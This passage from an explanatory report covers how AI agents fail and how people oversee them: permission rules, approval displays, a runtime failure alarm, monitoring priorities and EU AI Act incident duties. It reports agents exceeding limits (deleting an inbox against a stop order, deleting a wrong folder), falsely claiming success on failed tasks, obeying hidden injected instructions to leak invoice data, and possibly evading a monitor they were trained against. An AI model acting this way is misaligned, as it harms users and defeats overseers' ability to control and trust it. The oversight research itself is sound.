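| Flowchart of steps | 39% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% |

The tasks differed between designs, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. But participants' explanations support the result. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process. A sensible series of steps can still start from a wrong assumption, as with the agent that misunderstood "last year".

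Confirming an action's effect can catch a mistake before it does more damage. In the Gemini CLI case, looking for the missing folder would have done so. There is only indirect evidence that such checks raise success in general. The agent that Kumar and colleagues studied verifies information at each stage before acting on it and scored 82.9 on OSWorld, compared with 73.3 for the same model in its developer's own software. The two systems also differ in other ways, such as the use of a separate planner, so the checks may account for only part of the gain.

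A confirmation also has to compare the result with the user's request, and not only with what the agent intended.

### Limits on a bad choice

An agent that understands the situation and still chooses badly needs different priorities, which training can try to change, or less power to act on the ones it has. Anthropic later regretted not training Mythos 5 on impossible tasks, but the incident does not show how much that training would have helped.

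Telling an agent to be careful does not limit what it can do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recalls an AI safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. A program that blocks deletions does not depend on the agent following instructions.

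Permissions work only if people set them firmly. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A model reviewed the actions for the second group. The third group set rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

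Standing rules gave the least protection, with about 60% of excessive actions going ahead, compared with 40% when people decided on every action and 46% with the automated reviewer. The rules themselves rarely allowed these actions, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so left most decisions for later. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules. A firm "never" for deletions would have stopped the bookkeeper's agent, but it would also have kept the agent from doing its job. A better rule would forbid deleting anything that has no copy.

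Programs can enforce more specific rules of this kind. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents one that records which files an agent reads and what it makes from them, and blocks actions that would break the user's restrictions. In tests where planted text tried to misdirect agents, the program cut the share of runs with a harmful effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with little disruption to legitimate work. It blocks a harmful effect whether the agent misunderstood the planted text or knowingly obeyed it, so this kind of limit is useful even before anyone has diagnosed the failure.

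### Catching a misdirected click

The program around the model can catch an execution error by comparing what the agent meant to do with what is about to happen. In the run with the missing division, the agent intended to delete Invoices_2025, but its click selected Invoices_2026. If the program reads the selected folder's name from the operating system, it can detect the mismatch and block the Delete keypress.

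The same check would catch the misread digit, because that agent also believed it was deleting Invoices_2025. The check would not help if the agent misunderstood "last year" or chose badly, since in both cases it meant to select the 2026 folder.

Being able to undo an agent's actions limits the damage from any of the four failures, provided somebody notices in time. This claim is supported more by reasoning than by measured effects. Agents in *TRAJDEBUG* repaired most of the mistakes that did not ruin their runs, which suggests that they can often recover while recovery is still possible. But the agent studied by Kumar and colleagues claimed success in 64 of the 71 tasks it failed, so a user who waited for it to report a problem would seldom know there was anything to undo.

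### What an approver needs to see

A person asked to approve an irreversible action can refuse it whatever the cause of the agent's error, but approval helps only if the person can tell that something is wrong. In the misperception run, the agent would ask to delete Invoices_2025 and say, sincerely, that the archive drive has a copy. This is what the bookkeeper wants, and a bookkeeper who sees only the request can't discover that it rests on a misread digit.

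An execution error can get through in the same way, because the request names the folder that the agent means to delete. The remaining failures are easier to catch. If the agent misunderstood "last year", its request would name Invoices_2026, and the bookkeeper could spot the wrong year, unless the request mentioned only "last year's invoices". If the agent chose badly, an honest request would also name the 2026 folder.

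Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a participant adopt an agent's false belief. The participant was ordering pizza and side dishes, and the agent's log recorded that it had added three items to the cart, but the browser showed only two. The checklist of requirements has the same weakness. The researchers ticked a requirement if the agent had recorded meeting it, even if the record was wrong. Participants could discover such an error only by looking at the screenshots.

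Approvers therefore need facts that do not come from the agent's account. Hossain and colleagues tested how much difference such facts make. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file and ask for approval to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know what the file contains.

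Eighty volunteers, divided among four displays, each made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the approver saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
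| The above, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts may have helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two rows favours the final display by 7.9 points, but the interval runs from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 against it. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people let through 7 of 30 with each display.

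The final display quotes the user's instruction and shows the exact pending action. One sentence then connects the action to its history, for example by stating that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and will go to the auditor. The approver can open the events behind that sentence, and the display marks any missing evidence as missing. A program produces all of this by recording the agent's actions directly, without using the agent's descriptions of them. If the pending action changes after approval, the program checks it again.

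A good approval request to the bookkeeper would quote the instruction to archive last year's invoices and give the folder's name as it appears on the disk, Invoices_2026. It would also say that deletion is permanent and that the archive drive has no copy of this folder. The bookkeeper could then catch all four failures, as long as the program deleted only the folder named in the request.

Approval prompts often don't tell users enough to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a script called setup.py, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking,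 in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

### What better displays do not fix

Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with twelve people. Participants found errors faster than with the original interface, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, which suggests that a clear summary can make a wrong answer more convincing.

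Programmers have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no obvious sign. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and some had evidence of the defect but misread it. The overseers' mistakes thus included both failing to get the needed fact and failing to understand it.

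*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. But if the agent wrote the tests from the same misunderstanding as the code, they will pass even though the code is wrong. The developers also set limits in advance and worked out plans with the agent, which gave them a chance to correct a misunderstanding before the agent wrote code based on it.

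Watching an agent live has mixed effects. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on web pages designed to manipulate users, for example through hidden terms. Supervising the agent made them less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and became less aware of the rest of the page, and an overseer who does this will tend to miss what the agent missed.

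### Alarms during a run

Since people can't watch every step, a program could alert them when a run seems to be going wrong. Kumar and colleagues tried to detect such runs from an agent's behavior, without relying on its final report. They recorded an agent based on Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus model attempting 361 OSWorld tasks. It completed 290 and failed 71.

The agent often wrote that it was struggling, for instance that it had been "going in circles", and then declared the task done. Such statements appeared in 59 of 71 failed runs (83%) and 131 of 290 successful ones (45%). If a monitor raised an alarm at the first such statement in a run, more than two thirds of its alarms would be false, because far more runs succeeded than failed.

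The rate of these statements is more informative than their presence. It predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.76, meaning a randomly chosen failed run had a higher rate than a randomly chosen successful one about 76% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. But failed runs were also 2.4 times as long as successful ones, and the amount of text the agent produced predicted failure slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.80.

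The alarm combines six measurements, including these statements, the amount of text and how far each new screen differs from what successful runs would lead it to expect. At each step $t$ it adds them into a score $S_t$, which is higher when the run looks less like a normal success, and keeps a running total:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5).$$

The alarm sounds when $W_t$ reaches a threshold, which was 16.97 at the main setting. If every step scores 2.5, $W_t$ rises by 2 each time and the alarm sounds at the ninth step. After a single odd step, lower scores bring $W_t$ back down.

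Kumar and colleagues used only successful runs to set the threshold, choosing it so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 10% of successful runs would trigger the alarm. In practice 6.6% did. The alarm caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. That is about 30 real alarms and 19 false ones, few enough for a person to review, but 41 failures triggered no alarm.

An alarm is more useful if a supervisor can then rescue the run. When Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with a more sensitive alarm, it triggered a supervisor based on Claude Opus 5 on 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Giving every task a plan by Claude Opus 5 from the start also rescued 23, so the alarm matched that result while using the stronger model about half as often. Some of these recoveries were probably luck. The researchers did not test a supervisor that stepped in at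 random moments, which would have helped show how much the timing mattered.

The alarm works best when an agent struggles for a long time. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several programs, 22% on browser tasks and none on document or media-player tasks, where failed runs tended to be short and smooth. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan that contained wrong assumptions about the style the user wanted. That version would have scored 0.29, while the same agent scored 0.99 when it received the right content, although nothing in its behavior distinguished the two runs.

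An agent with a confident false belief has no reason to hesitate, so this kind of alarm can't detect the belief. The bookkeeper's agent would probably not set it off in any of the four runs, since each takes only a few clicks. The alarm also helps little with diagnosis, because signals from the runs were close to chance at predicting whether a better plan would fix a failure. Even if the alarm goes off at the right moment, someone still has to work out what to change, just as some models could explain failures better than they could prevent them.

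Misjudgment raises a further problem, because an agent that knowingly does something wrong might avoid writing anything that triggers the alarm. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that their method works against such an agent. They advise developers never to train an agent against its own monitor, since that would teach it to evade detection.

### Deciding which actions to monitor

Developers have to choose safeguards before they know how an agent will fail. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025 by authors from companies, universities and civil society, proposes choosing them by what the agent can do. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behavior, flags anomalies, and then stops the agent or alerts a person. The need for it depends on three things:

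- The stakes are high if the agent handles sensitive data or affects someone's health, and low if it summarises documents.
- Payments, deletions and sent messages are hard to reverse, whereas actions in a test environment are easy to undo.
- An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more ways than one with a fixed procedure.

By these criteria, the bookkeeper's deletion needs strong controls even if the agent has never made a mistake. The report recommends controls before an action, during it and across the whole run, because no single control catches everything. The results above support that advice, since a behavioral alarm misses short failures that a check of the selected folder could catch.

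The report also warns that monitoring can cost as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated system may overwhelm people with alerts or miss serious failures. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), published ten months later by the same lead author, argues that no mature system yet exists for monitoring agents in the numbers that companies are deploying. It recommends detailed logs and checks for high-risk uses and lighter ones elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, cut the extra computation needed for its misuse filters from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more intensive one only on what looked risky.

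### What EU law asks after an incident

When a high-risk AI system causes serious harm, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name, to report the incident to the national authority. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

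A provider must tell the authorities before it carries out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule matters particularly when establishing the stage of a failure, because an engineer who suspects misperception and raises the screenshot resolution on the only copy of the system could make the original error impossible to reproduce.

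These duties do not yet bind providers in practice. Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted in July postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies those rules from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same dates for the reporting duty.

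The EU AI Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act also requires developers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones, to report incidents.

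These developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers who sign the code must report the chain of events, the model's involvement, a root-cause analysis and any corrective action. They must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the first deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

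Both sets of deadlines depend on the harm and its connection to the AI system, so a death caused by a misread sensor has the same deadline as one caused by a bad decision. The stage at which the agent failed matters for the root-cause analysis and the choice of corrective action. If investigators establish only that the agent deleted the wrong folder, they can't tell whether it needs sharper screenshots or narrower permissions. To identify the stage, they need the kind of records that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping.

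### Whether liability depends on the stage

Who pays for the damage depends mostly on contract, negligence and product liability law, which differ between countries, and not on the reporting rules. Broadly, courts ask whether someone broke an agreement, failed to take reasonable care or supplied a defective product. The answers do not depend directly on whether an agent misperceived, misinterpreted or misjudged, so the stage of failure is unlikely to settle liability on its own.

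Attributing a failure to a particular cause can be useful evidence about who could have prevented the harm. If an agent clicks in the wrong place because the program around the model left out a division when calculating the coordinates, that points to whoever wrote the program. If the model knowingly destroys the only copy of a file, that raises questions about its training. In either case, a business that switched off approval for deletions may share the responsibility.

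A finding of misperception does not clear the developer either. If the agent misread the folder's name because someone had set the screenshots too small for anyone to read it, a court could still ask whether that setting was reasonable for an agent with permission to delete files.
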